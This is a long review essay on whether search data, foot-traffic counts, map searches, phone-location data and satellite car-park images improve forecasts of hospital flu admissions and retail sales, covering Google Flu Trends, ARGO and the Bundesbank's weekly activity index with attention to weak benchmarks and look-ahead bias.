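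If the researchers downloaded their data after the number of zeros jumped in February 2024, the raw series also contained more zeros than a forecaster would have seen in 2022 or 2023.

The researchers' "1-week-ahead" forecasts were closer to nowcasts than that term suggests. Their equation relates each week's admissions to searches in the same week. Official admissions figures come out a week late, so when a week's searches are complete, the latest official figure is for the week before. Searches therefore help fill a gap in the official data that a hospital does not have in its own records.

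The benchmark also had no seasonal term, although flu peaks every winter. The researchers did not report a naive forecast. US hospitals did not have to report flu admissions until February 2022, and the earlier figures used to fit the models were estimates based on other flu data.

The 58% reduction at the national level is statistically uncertain. The Diebold-Mariano value of 1.73 is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test for improvement, and a second test found no significant difference in the average error (p = 0.37). This could happen if most of the improvement came from a few weeks with very large errors, probably near the winter peaks. The two seasons contain only two such peaks.

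Cleaned search data reduced forecast error in 88% of the states. The reduction was highly significant in a test on all 4,080 weekly state forecasts, but the test treated the forecasts as independent, even though flu tends to rise and fall in many states at once.

In the 2026 journal version of the study, Djorno and colleagues extended the forecasts to three weeks ahead and used several statistical and machine-learning models. They again found that cleaned search data improved accuracy, while raw search data often made the statistical models worse. The abstract no longer includes the 58% and 24% figures.

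Both versions cover only flu. The researchers point out that useful search terms may be harder to find in other fields, because flu's symptoms and season are so well understood.

### Whether searches lead or follow cases

People may search for a symptom because they have it or because they have read about it. Someone with COVID-19 might lose their sense of smell, search for "loss of smell", take a test and appear in the case count several days later. News reports about rising cases may also lead healthy people to search for the symptom. Velichko and Mahmoud cite studies in which these searches came one to three weeks before cases, and others in which they came at the same time or later, especially after heavy media coverage.

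Their own study tested both directions in the same way. They forecast each series 1 to 14 days ahead, first from its own previous 14 days alone and then with the previous 14 days of the other series added. Both forecasts used the same dates, settings and type of model, one that combines many small decision trees. They repeated the test in 400-day windows, fitting the models on the first 60% of each window and testing them on the rest.

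The table shows the average change in typical error for five US pairs.

| Search term and paired series | Forecasts of the paired series when searches are added | Forecasts of searches when the paired series is added |
|---|---|---|
| "loss of smell", reported cases | 9.9% lower | 1.8% higher |
| "covid vaccine", vaccinations | 2.5% lower | 15.8% higher |
| "covid symptoms", hospital patients | 1.8% higher | 10.3% higher |
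| "covid test", share of tests that are positive | 7.0% higher | 1.9% lower |
| "flu", reported COVID-19 cases | 15.0% higher | 24.5% higher |

Searches for "loss of smell" helped to predict cases, but cases did not help to predict those searches, so the searches mostly led cases. For "covid test", cases slightly improved forecasts of searches, while the searches worsened forecasts of the share of tests that were positive.

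Searches for "loss of smell" helped more at longer forecast horizons, cutting the error by about 1% one day ahead and 18% fourteen days ahead. Tomorrow's case count is usually close to today's, especially in smoothed figures like these, so searches can add little to past cases, but past cases are a poorer guide two weeks ahead. Searches for "covid vaccine" helped most about a week ahead, when they cut the error by around 5%, and hardly at all after two weeks.

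The gain from "loss of smell" searches may partly reflect a weak benchmark. Models built from decision trees cannot forecast far outside the range of the data used to fit them, so they do badly when a new wave rises above earlier ones. Searches might partly make up for this, but so might a naive forecast, which the researchers did not report. Searches reduced the error in 64% of the US windows but only 31% of the windows worldwide.

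Velichko and Mahmoud's most relevant test for hospitals used searches for "covid symptoms" to forecast the number of patients in hospital. Adding these searches reduced the error in 57% of windows but slightly increased it on average. Wang and colleagues, whom they cite, had more favourable results. Search data improved their forecasts of new US admissions one and two weeks ahead, though by less at two weeks. The results may differ because the number of patients in hospital changes more slowly than new admissions, so its past values predict it better.

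In England, Mellor and colleagues found that searches and other online signals led admissions by roughly 5 to 20 days in many hospital groups, but the lead varied between regions and between waves. A model fitted to a wave with a 20-day lead would predict admissions too late if the next wave's lead were 5 days.

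## Tests of foot-traffic data on sales

Because store visits happen so close to a sale, they explain sales well but give a forecaster little warning. A shop can also have more visitors without selling more.

### More visitors, same sales

A shop's sales are the product of three numbers:

$$\text{sales} = \text{visits} \times \text{share of visitors who buy} \times \text{average spending per buyer}$$

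Suppose 200 people visit the running-shoe shop in a week, 20% of them buy, and each buyer spends $90. The shop takes $3,600. The next week, visits rise 10% to 220, but the extra 20 people only come in to get out of the rain. The shop still has 40 buyers, so the share who buy falls to 18.2% and sales stay at $3,600. A model that valued every visitor at the first week's average of $18 would have forecast $3,960.

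Real shops can show larger gaps between changes in visits and changes in sales. HeadCount's *Traffic Trouble* (2016) describes a store where visits rose 16% in a year while sales fell 3%, because the share of visitors who bought fell 17%. In another store, visits fell 16% and sales rose 4%. HeadCount, which analyses visitor counts for retailers, calls such results "not uncommon", but it has an interest in persuading shops to track more than visits.

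A faulty counter that starts counting some people twice can produce the same pattern.

The share of visitors who buy also tends to fall when a shop is busy. *Effect of Traffic on Sales and Conversion Rates of Retail Stores* found this at a clothing retailer, where sales rose proportionally less than visits. When visitor and staff numbers were average, one more visitor an hour added about $10 to hourly sales. The increase was larger when more staff were on duty.

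Chuang, Oliva and Perdikaki, in *Traffic-Based Labor Planning in Retail Stores*, estimated the effect of staffing from a year of weekly data on 46 stores of a US women's clothing chain. Their formula is

$$S = a\,N^{b}\,e^{cN/L}$$

where $S$ is sales per hour, $N$ is visitors per hour and $L$ is the number of staff. Each store has its own $a$, which captures its location, size and other fixed features. The estimates for the whole chain were $b = 0.813$ and $c = -0.031$. Because $c$ is negative, sales suffer when each member of staff has more visitors to serve.

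The average store had about 68 visitors an hour and 5.4 staff. According to the formula, 10% more visitors would raise its sales by about 8% if it also had 10% more staff, but by only about 4% if staffing stayed the same. A forecaster therefore needs to know staffing levels as well as visitor numbers.

### Visits that have not happened yet

The number of people who visit a shoe shop on a Saturday can explain much of that day's sales, but by evening the tills have already recorded those sales. To use visitor numbers when ordering shoes for week 12, the owner would need to know in week 10 how many people will visit in week 12.

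Sales forecasts would still have large errors even if the number of visitors were known in advance. Chuang and colleagues fitted their formula to the first 40 weeks of the year and used it to predict sales in the last 12. The predictions had a MAPE of 14%, even though they used the actual visits and staffing for each of those weeks, which no forecaster would have. The formula explained 82% of the variation in sales, but much of that variation came from differences between large and small stores, which a retailer can see from last year's accounts.

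The test didn't include a benchmark forecast based on past sales, so it doesn't show whether using visits was more accurate. The 14% may be hard to beat, because the 12 weeks included the holiday season, when visits rose by as much as 90%.

Past visits predicted future visits fairly well in ordinary weeks. Exponential smoothing had an error of 9% and ARIMA 7%, apparently over the six weeks before the holidays. A forecaster could put these predictions into the sales formula, but like predicted searches, they would add no information beyond past visits and the calendar.

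Some visit forecasts have been much less accurate. *Retail Sales Force Scheduling Based on Store Traffic Forecasting* (Lam and colleagues, 1998) used hourly records of sales, visitors and staff from one store. Its forecasts of visits two weeks ahead had an average error of about 30%, according to *Forecasting Key Retail Performance Indicators Using Interpretable Regression* (Panay, Baloian and colleagues, 2021). Visits to one store over short periods probably vary more than weekly visits to a whole chain.

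Panay and colleagues forecast visits, the share of visitors who buy, and sales up to 28 days ahead for 20 stores. They used four years of hourly data from a Chilean company that counts shoppers with overhead cameras. Their method did about as well as the best earlier ones and also showed which inputs mattered most. They compared forecasting methods, so this result doesn't measure how much the visit counts contributed to the sales forecasts. They also kept only the stores with the longest complete records, and a retailer with gaps in its data might do worse.

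Look-ahead also occurs in foot-traffic studies. According to Panay and colleagues, Abrishami and colleagues forecast visits to shops, gyms and restaurants over the coming month using data on visits from the week before each forecast day. A manager planning the fourth week at the start of the month would not yet have that data.

### Better staffing without better forecasts

Visit counts may be more useful for scheduling staff than for forecasting sales. A shop that bases its rota on past sales can repeat its mistakes. If some visitors left without buying last Saturday because there were too few staff, the shop could take the low sales as a sign of low demand and schedule too few again next Saturday.

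Lam and colleagues concluded that the store they studied might be seriously understaffed and that more salespeople would raise its profits. Mani, Kesavan and Swaminathan found that all 41 stores of a large chain had too few staff during a three-hour daily peak (*Estimating the impact of understaffing on sales and profitability in retail stores*).

Chuang and colleagues calculated what the clothing chain they studied could have earned by setting each week's staffing from visits in the previous two weeks. In the six weeks before the holidays, profits would have been 0.3% below the best possible, compared with 3.2% below for the chain's actual staffing. During the holidays, the gaps were 2.5% and 10.7%. On average, each store would have made about $2,400 more a week.

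The researchers calculated these hypothetical profits from their own sales formula and assumed a wage of $15 an hour because they did not know what the chain paid. If the formula overstates the effect of staffing, it also overstates the gain.

Most of the improvement came from using a better number of staff per visitor rather than from accurate forecasts, because profits barely change when staffing is slightly wrong. Staffing plans based on a simple exponential smoothing forecast of visits also beat the chain's actual plans. Plans fixed two weeks ahead did too, and their profits were only about 0.2 percentage points further from the best possible profit than those of plans fixed one week ahead.

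### Demand hidden by empty shelves

When a product sells out, visit counts contain information about demand that sales records do not. Suppose a supermarket stocks three loaves of one kind of bread each day and sells all three on a day with 600 visitors and again on a day with 1,200. Recorded sales are the same on both days, but if about 0.5% of visitors want a loaf, expected demand was three loaves on the first day and six on the second.

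Hedenstierna and colleagues (2017), in *Footfall for finer food forecasts*, developed this idea for a Scandinavian retailer with several hundred stores. The stores receive fresh bread every morning and throw away what is left at night. The profit on a loaf is small, so it pays to order too little. The retailer aims for only about a 30% chance of meeting all of a day's demand, so most kinds of bread should sell out on most days.

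Their method estimates the share of visitors who want each loaf. When some bread is left at closing time, sales equal demand. When it sells out, the method uses only the fact that demand was at least as large as the stock. It then finds the share that makes the whole record of sales, stock and visits most probable, and multiplies that share by the average number of visits.

The researchers proved that visits do not improve the estimate of average demand if the shop never sells out. If $\bar d$ is average daily demand and $\bar f$ is average daily visits, the estimated share who buy is $\bar d/\bar f$. Multiplying it by average visits gives

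$$\bar f \times \frac{\bar d}{\bar f} = \bar d$$

which the shop could have calculated from its sales alone.

They then tested the method on simulated sales in which stock-outs did happen. The store had an average of 800 visitors a day, four of whom wanted the loaf. In 50,000 simulations of 25 days each, forecasts that used visit counts had practically the same errors and profits as forecasts that didn't.

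One reason is that shops order whole loaves. Any estimate of average demand between 3.62 and 4.76 leads to an order for three, so a slightly better estimate rarely changes the order.

Visits did have one advantage, for loaves that the shop had stopped ordering. If a new loaf sold 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 1 in its first six days, its average demand would be 1.17 a day. When average demand is below 1.20, the chance that nobody wants the loaf on a given day is more than 30%, so the ordering rule sets the order to zero. The shop then records no more sales of the loaf, and a forecast based only on sales never changes.

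If the forecast uses visit counts, the estimate can still rise. In a shop that averages 800 visitors a day, an increase to about 826 would be enough to restart orders, even without new evidence that customers want the loaf. If the first week was unlucky and the number of visitors stays the same, the loaf stays off the shelves.

The study measured profit but not waste. It also simulated a constant average number of visitors, so it didn't test visitor counts when the average changes, which is when they might help most. Suppose the shoe shop's usual 200 visitors a week fall to 150, and its 40 buyers to 30. If people arrive independently, chance alone makes weekly visitors vary by about 14 and buyers by about 6. The drop is 3.5 times the normal variation for visitors but only 1.6 times for buyers, so the owner would have stronger evidence of a real decline from the door counter than from the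 till.

A supermarket may be able to estimate foot traffic from its sales records, without a visitor counter. Chuang and colleagues note that nearly everyone who enters a grocery store buys something, so the number of receipts is close to the number of visits. Hedenstierna and colleagues likewise suggest estimating visits from the retailer's till records.

### From the street into the shop

A pedestrian count is a less direct measure of sales than a count of people entering a shop, because most people who pass do not go in. *Footfall, attraction and conversion; a retail empirical generalisation* (2017) measured entry and purchase rates for competing shops in different locations. About 4% of passers-by entered each shop, and on average 43% of those who entered bought something. The rates were so similar across brands and places that the study proposes a "law-like relationship" between footfall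 and retail sales.

Such a relationship would be useful for choosing where to open a shop, but less useful for forecasting next week's sales at one shop. If 2,500 people pass in a week, these rates give 100 visitors and 43 buyers. Chance alone would make the number of buyers vary by between six and seven, or 15%. If 10% more people pass the following week, the shop should gain about four buyers, which is less than that chance variation.

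At a large store with 100 times as many passers-by, chance variation would fall to about 1.5%, so a 10% rise would be easy to distinguish from it. However, the averages come from comparing shops, and the rates on one street may change from week to week.

Street counts must also be available before the sales forecast is made. *Identify Optimal Pedestrian Flow Forecasting Methods in Great Britain Retail Areas* tested forecasts of pedestrian counts over three weeks in July and August 2019. A neural network designed for sequences had the lowest error at 84% of the 314 locations, but simpler methods did better at some of the others. The study did not look at sales. The test was also easy, because daily and weekly patterns mostly repeat over three summer weeks without a public holiday.

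### German shopping streets before and during the pandemic

Pedestrian counts might be more useful to a statistical office, which has to wait for shops to report their sales. Germany's Federal Statistical Office, Destatis, publishes retail turnover 30 to 45 days after the end of each month, but it receives pedestrian counts daily. If the two move together, the counts could show a change in retail sales about a month before the turnover figures do.

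Destatis' *Early indicator of short-term economic trends based on pedestrian frequencies* (2022) compares the year-on-year change in shop turnover across Germany with the change in pedestrians at four points in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne. It counts only people who passed during shopping hours, from Monday to Saturday. The correlation was about 0.7 from May 2019 to September 2022, but much lower in the nine months before the pandemic.

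| Standard deviation of year-on-year changes | May 2019 to January 2020 | February 2020 to September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail turnover | 2.48 | 7.64 |
| Pedestrians | 4.83 | 112.59 |

The figure of 112.59 partly reflects how percentage changes work. If a lockdown cuts the number of people in a street from 1,000 an hour to 200, the count falls by 80%, but it rises by 400% if they all return a year later. German streets were nearly empty during the lockdowns of late 2020 and early 2021, so the percentage increases for the following winter and spring were enormous.

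One such shock can create a high correlation between otherwise unrelated series. Suppose that over 20 ordinary months, changes in turnover and pedestrian numbers are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2.5% for turnover and 5% for pedestrians. These standard deviations are close to the German figures before the pandemic. Then the government closes the shops for one month, turnover falls 20% and the number of pedestrians falls 60%. The correlation over all 21 months is about 0.81. With four such months instead of one, it is about 0.94.

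The correlation is real in that the closures reduced both foot traffic and turnover. But a forecaster who knew the closure dates could have predicted much of the fall in turnover without pedestrian counts. The correlation is also very little help in judging whether a 5% rise in pedestrians in an ordinary November means that shops are selling more.

The low correlation before the pandemic isn't strong evidence either. With only nine months of data, the standard error of the correlation is about one-third. Both series also changed little in those months, so noise could easily hide a modest relationship.

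The pedestrian counts were at some disadvantage in this comparison because the turnover figures included supermarkets, which are mostly outside the main shopping streets. The correlation was higher when Destatis used figures without supermarkets. Four measuring points also had to represent every shopping street in the country.

Destatis drew no firm conclusion and planned to continue the comparison once it had enough data to adjust for seasonal effects. It had compared changes in foot traffic and turnover in the same month and made no forecasts. To find out whether the counts would improve a nowcast, it would have to add them to a model that already used past turnover, the calendar and, for the pandemic, the closure dates.

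### Map searches and phone locations

Some people look up a shop on a map before visiting it. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring economic activity in China with mobile big data*, used searches on Baidu Maps, a popular Chinese map service, as a substitute for visit counts. They first compared the searches with visits estimated from phone locations at two shopping malls over 74 days. Visits one day and seven days earlier together explained 73% of the variation in daily visits at one mall and 77% at the other. Adding the same day's map searches raised these figures to 91% and 93%.

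They then counted searches for Apple's flagship stores in mainland China. In the last quarter of 2015, searches were 15.4% higher than a year earlier, and Apple's revenue in Greater China rose 14%. In the next quarter, searches fell 24.5% and revenue fell 26%. For the second quarter of 2016, Dong and colleagues forecast a 34% fall in revenue, a month before Apple announced a fall of 33%.

This forecast was made before the figure was known, and it came very close. But it was a single forecast, based on two earlier quarters, and a naive forecast that repeated the previous quarter's 26% fall would have missed by only seven percentage points.

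All six researchers were Baidu employees or interns when they did the work. Their employment doesn't make the figures wrong, but outsiders cannot easily repeat the study because it uses Baidu's private search records. They would also want to know how well the method worked for other companies and in later quarters.

A test on Chinese cinemas is more informative because it covered many forecasts and included a matched comparison. Dong and colleagues estimated daily box-office takings across China in the second half of 2015. Their benchmark used takings from one day and seven days earlier. Adding map searches for cinemas on the day being estimated cut the mean absolute error by 67%, to 13.2 million yuan, compared with average daily takings of 118 million yuan.

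This is a far larger gain than any that search data produced for shops or hospitals, but the benchmark was weak. It left out film releases, the number of screens and public holidays, all of which a cinema chain knows in advance. These omissions led to an error that must have been about 40 million yuan, or a third of average takings. The estimates were also nowcasts, available about a day before the official figures. They would come too late to help a cinema decide how many staff to schedule that evening.

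The map searches may also have revealed errors in the sales figures. The producer of one hit film reportedly inflated the film's takings with midnight screenings to almost empty halls. From 25 August to 16 September, recorded takings at about 30 cinemas owned by the producer rose well above what map searches predicted, but takings at 30 other cinemas did not. If the takings were false, a model that matched them more closely would have measured demand less accurately.

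In *Financial Reporting and Consumer Behavior*, US researchers Noh, So and Zhu (2021) used phone-location data from SafeGraph to study visits to listed companies' stores from January 2017 to February 2020. When visits to a company's stores rose, its revenue tended to rise too. The comparison is within each company, so the result doesn't simply reflect large companies having more visitors.

Noh and colleagues' main finding was that daily visits to a company's stores rose by about 2% three to six days after it announced its earnings, apparently because the news drew attention to the stores. Such a rise can mislead forecasters because, as the researchers point out, people might visit more without buying more. Companies with larger rises did go on to report higher sales, which suggests that at least some of the extra visitors bought something. But the study tested only whether visits and revenue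 were related, not whether visits improved a forecast of revenue.

### Car parks from space

Satellite images are now used to count the cars parked at thousands of stores and gauge how the stores are doing. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2024) used images of car parks at 44 large US retailers, including Walmart and Target, from 2011 to 2017. The data came from a commercial supplier, RS Metrics, but the researchers worked at universities.

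For each retailer and quarter, they divided the number of parked cars by the number of spaces, and calculated how much this fill rate had changed since the same quarter a year earlier. They used only stores with images from both years, so opening new stores did not affect the result.

The images covered only 58% of each retailer's stores on average. The satellite passes once, between late morning and early afternoon, so the images miss evening shoppers. They also don't show the inside of multi-storey car parks or anything under cloud.

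Growth in the fill rate had a correlation of 0.38 with growth in sales at existing stores in the same quarter. Katona and colleagues found that the images also added information beyond the previous quarter's sales growth, though past growth was a much stronger predictor. A one-standard-deviation rise in fill-rate growth was associated with 0.8 percentage points more sales growth, compared with 4.4 points for a one-standard-deviation rise in past sales growth.

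These figures imply a partial correlation of about 0.23 between car-park growth and sales growth, after controlling for past sales growth. A correlation of that size would reduce the typical forecast error by about 3%, by the formula used for the shoe shop. Even this is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers estimated the relationship and measured its strength on the same 650 observations.

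The improvement may be larger than the 3% average when trade is poor. Falls in the fill rate affected predicted sales growth nearly three times as much as rises of the same size. Perhaps a retailer that loses customers almost always loses sales, while the people in extra cars may only browse.

### Accuracy and trading profit

Katona and colleagues also tested whether investors could make money from the images. Their strategy was to buy shares each quarter in the 25% of retailers whose fill rates grew most and bet against the 25% whose fill rates grew least. Over the three days around the earnings announcement, the first group's shares did 1.7% better than expected, and the second group's did 3.1% worse. The total gain was about 4.7% after the fees for borrowing shares.

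A profit of this size means that the images contained some information that other investors had not yet used, but the images may not have made sales forecasts much more accurate. Growth in the fill rate had a correlation of only 0.12 with the change in a company's share price around its announcement, so the strategy was often wrong about individual companies but made money on average over many trades.

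Even if the images predicted sales perfectly, the strategy would make nothing if every investor bought them, because share prices would already reflect them. The profits also exclude the price of the data, which the researchers put at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. A small investor can't recover that cost, though a large hedge fund can.

Dong and colleagues also used weekly map searches for banks and other financial businesses to decide whether to buy or bet against the Shanghai share index. From January 2014 to April 2016, this strategy earned about 49% a year, compared with 17.5% for holding the index. They ignored trading fees, although the strategy could trade every week, and the period included an unusual boom and crash. They did not test here whether map searches can forecast a shop's sales.

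Investors value these signals largely because they have to wait for a company to report its sales. The company gets those figures from its tills every night, so it would learn little from images of its own car parks, though it might learn more from images of a competitor's.

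## Forecasting systems run live for years

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from backtests, in which the researchers already had the outcomes when they built the model. A live system has to publish each estimate before anyone knows the outcome, when the official figures available are still incomplete. Live use also shows whether the link between signal and demand lasts after the forecaster has finalized the model.

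Few such systems have run in public for long. The best documented are Google Flu Trends, which ran from November 2008 to August 2015, and a weekly index of German economic activity that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has calculated since May 2020.

### How Google Flu Trends worked

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. Flu Trends estimated the same percentage from searches with a delay of about a day, so it was a nowcast of one kind of demand for medical care.

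*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how Google and the CDC built Google Flu Trends. They counted weekly searches in nine US regions for each of the 50 million most common queries, then ranked the queries by how well each one alone predicted doctor visits in each region. They added up the top queries one at a time and kept the first 45, the number that predicted best on weeks left out of the fitting. Accuracy fell sharply when they added the 81st query, "oscar nominations", and the top 100 also included queries about high school basketball, which has the same season as flu.

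The final model was

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} + \varepsilon$$

where $P$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, $Q$ is the share of all searches that belong to the 45, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The logarithms keep the estimate between 0 and 100%. Because the model had a single coefficient $\beta_1$ for all 45 searches together, it couldn't give less weight to one of them if people started using it differently.

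Ginsberg and colleagues fitted the model to 1,152 data points from 128 weeks in nine regions. The regions mostly have flu at the same time, so the data covered only four flu seasons. Of the 50 million candidate searches, some were likely to match flu levels in those four winters by chance or because they were also popular in winter.

The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures over 42 later weeks. Ginsberg and colleagues did not compare the model with a benchmark, but they warned that worried healthy people might search for flu and push the estimates too high.

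### The pandemic it missed

The CDC had supplied no figures for weeks outside the flu season, so the model had no summer data to train on. In April 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1 (swine flu), began spreading in the US.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared Google Flu Trends estimates with medical records. From May to August 2009, the national estimates stayed below normal for the time of year and captured only about 3% of the extra visits that doctors reported. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency visits, while the highest Flu Trends estimate was 1.4%.

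Researchers from Google and the CDC looked for the reason in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). They report that 48% of the search volume in the model concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than expected from the number of flu patients. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked doctor visits closely. People may also use different search terms when they fall ill in summer. In the first weeks of the pandemic, they also went to the doctor more readily with mild symptoms.

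Google launched a rebuilt model in September 2009 that used about 160 searches instead of about 40. Only 11 searches were in both models. In the first wave of the pandemic, the new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.29 for the old model. But Google had fitted the new model to data from that wave, so the 0.95 is no evidence that it would have detected the pandemic at the time.

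Google also replaced its published estimates for earlier years with those of the new model. The new estimates followed the pandemic well, so the original system's failure to do so is visible only in estimates saved at the time.

Olson and colleagues measured how much of the variance in flu-like illness each model explained, both in the period used to fit it and in later use.

| Area | Original model, fitting period | Original model, later use | Rebuilt model, fitting period | Rebuilt model, later use |
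|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 91% | 64% | 94% | 73% |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 79% | 27% | 77% | 57% |
| New York | 89% | 3% | 51% | 77% |

The fit got worse in five of the six cases. The exception, the rebuilt model in New York, started from a poor fit.

Even these figures can make a system look better than it is, because a high correlation doesn't mean that the estimates are at the right level. If the true percentages are 2, 4 and 6 and the estimates are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the correlation is perfect even though the estimates are much too low. During the 2012–13 flu season, the national estimates explained 90% of the variance in the CDC's figures but put the extra illness at 2.7 times the recorded amount.

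### Two years of estimates that were too high

At the peak of that season, doctors reported flu-like illness in 6.1% of visits, while Flu Trends estimated 10.6%. The overestimates had started much earlier, and from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, Flu Trends was too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a study of the following season, continues work the same researchers published in *Science* in March 2014. There, they compared three estimates of the current week's flu-like illness.

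| Estimate | MAE, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Earlier CDC figures and the time of year | 0.311 |
| All of these together, with Flu Trends' own recent errors | 0.232 |

Flu Trends alone had a 56% larger error than a simple forecast from past CDC figures, but adding it to those figures cut the error by 25%. The searches therefore contained information that the official data lacked, even during the years when Flu Trends was publicly failing. The combined model could use that information because it included Flu Trends' latest errors. If Flu Trends had been too high last week, it was probably too high this week too, and the model could adjust for that.

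The results in the second row are probably somewhat too good, because the CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, and the comparison did not account for this.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the overestimates. One is overfitting, meaning the model learned coincidences in its training data. This is a good explanation for 2009, when a model trained on winter data was applied to a spring epidemic. It is less convincing for 2011, because by then the rebuilt model had matched national figures closely for two seasons.

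Google blamed its overestimates in the 2012–13 season on heavy news coverage that led healthy people to search for flu, as Ginsberg and colleagues had feared. According to InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It*, Google had a method for detecting such surges but expected them to last three days to a week, and that winter they lasted for months. News coverage probably increased the largest errors, but it can't easily explain why the estimates were already more than 50% too high in the mild 2011–12 season.

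The critics in *Science* suspected that changes to Google's search page had contributed to the system's errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. If people who searched for flu then clicked on suggested searches about treatments, the search count would rise even if no more people were sick. The timing fits, and searches about treating flu and telling it from a cold rose and fell with the system's errors. But Google never published the search terms its model used, so outsiders couldn't test this directly.

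Whatever the cause, Google could have limited the damage by comparing its estimates with the CDC's figures as they came out. According to Stefansen, a Google engineer, it used official data only to retrain the model once a year and left the model unchanged during the season (*Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, 2014). InformationWeek, however, reported that Google had skipped the yearly update because the 2009 model was doing well.

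For the 2014–15 season, Google introduced a Flu Trends model that took in CDC data throughout the season. In August 2015, it closed the public site and a similar service for dengue fever, and passed the search data to research groups and the CDC (Google, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015). Google told MobiHealthNews that the closure did not reflect doubts about accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

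### What the same searches could have done

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, repeated the comparison using the CDC's figures as first published, which health officials had at the time. Each week they fitted a random forest to the previous weeks' official figures and Flu Trends estimates, and used it to correct the newest estimate. This cut the squared error of Flu Trends by 44%, excluding 2012–13.

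Comparing the corrected estimates with a forecast from official data alone is a fairer test of the searches. In those four seasons, the corrected estimates' typical error was about 15% lower than that forecast's. In 2012–13, the correction removed 89% of Flu Trends' squared error, but the typical error was still about 20% higher than that of the forecast without searches.

Kandula and Shaman also report a squared error of 0.215 for the corrected estimates and 0.143 for the CDC's first figures. This contradicts their statement that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figure for the same week. The searches did have the advantage of arriving about a week earlier.

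That extra week also improved forecasts of the coming weeks. Adding the search estimates, corrected weekly, to official data reduced the typical error of forecasts one to four weeks ahead by about 11% on average. When Kandula and Shaman added the uncorrected estimates instead, the forecasts were no better than those without search data in ordinary seasons, and much worse when the 2012–13 season was included.

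Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019), in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, reached a similar conclusion with a stronger flu model. Nowcasts from internet data improved the model's short-term forecasts most and hardly improved its forecasts of the timing and height of the season's peak.

Olson and colleagues found that New York City's emergency departments already reported flu-like illness within about a day, as fast as Flu Trends and more accurately.

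### ARGO, a model that keeps relearning

The best-known successor to Flu Trends is ARGO ("AutoRegression with GOogle search data"). Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, designed it to fix three faults in Flu Trends: its coefficients were fixed, it combined all searches into a single total, and it didn't use past flu figures.

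ARGO is an ARX model that uses flu levels going back about a year, together with 100 search series. It is refitted every week to the latest two years of data, and the lasso drops the series that add little. On average, only 14 of the 100 searches added enough to the past flu figures to stay in the model.

Yang and colleagues tested ARGO on data from March 2009 to July 2015. The table shows each method's MAE relative to the naive forecast. The autoregressive model uses data from the previous three weeks.

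| Period | ARGO | Flu Trends alone | Autoregressive model with Flu Trends | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.65 | 1.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2009 pandemic | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 2010–11 season | 0.57 | 1.26 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 2011–12 season | 0.75 | 3.28 | 1.31 | 0.95 |
| 2012–13 season | 0.65 | 5.03 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 2013–14 season | 0.39 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
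| 2014–15 season | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The Flu Trends figure for the pandemic comes at least partly from the model Google rebuilt afterwards, so it doesn't show the original failure.

In the matched comparison in the last two columns, adding Flu Trends to past flu figures improved forecasts in three periods and worsened them in the other three, even though the researchers refitted both models every week. In 2011–12, the two-year fitting window was still full of weeks when Flu Trends had been roughly right, so the model gave it too much weight. In 2013–14, Google had retrained Flu Trends and its estimates had improved, but the window was now full of weeks when they had been far too high.

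ARGO avoided most of this trouble because it could change the weight of each search term separately. In the first week of the pandemic, its estimate was too low because it relied on past flu levels. A week later, it had shifted weight to the search terms. In 2012–13 it missed the peak by one week, compared with about four weeks for Flu Trends.

Over the whole period, ARGO's error was 30% lower than the autoregressive model's. Some of this improvement may have come from data other than searches, because ARGO also used a year of past flu figures and the autoregressive model used three weeks. The comparison didn't include a version of ARGO without searches, which would have shown how much they contributed.

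ARGO's results also come from a backtest, though a careful one. Yang and colleagues repeated the backtest with the official figures as first published, and the errors hardly changed. They also ran ARGO on 25 different downloads of Google Trends data, and on average it was still more accurate than the other methods. They expect ARGO to recover quickly if Google changes its search page, but only live use can test that.

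### The Bundesbank's weekly index

The German index measures economic activity as a whole, not just consumer demand. It is still useful here because it includes both searches and pedestrian counts, and the bank has run it through a crisis and several quieter years.

The Bundesbank's *Methodology Weekly activity index* lists nine fast indicators. Three are Google search series, for "unemployment", "short-time work" and "state support". Another counts pedestrians in shopping streets in 21 cities. The rest are electricity use, truck tolls, flights, air pollution and card payments. The index also includes monthly industrial output and quarterly gross domestic product (GDP).

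For each weekly series, the bank compares the average of the latest 13 weeks with the average of the 13 weeks before. It then uses principal component analysis to measure the common movement in all the series, by finding the weighted combination that captures the most joint variation. At the end of a quarter, the bank can convert the result into an estimate of GDP growth.

*An unconventional weekly economic activity index for Germany* (Eraslan and Götz, 2020) reports a correlation of about 0.9 between the index and GDP growth since 2004. But the index values before May 2020 were calculated retrospectively, GDP is one of the index's inputs, and the period includes the huge fall and recovery of 2020.

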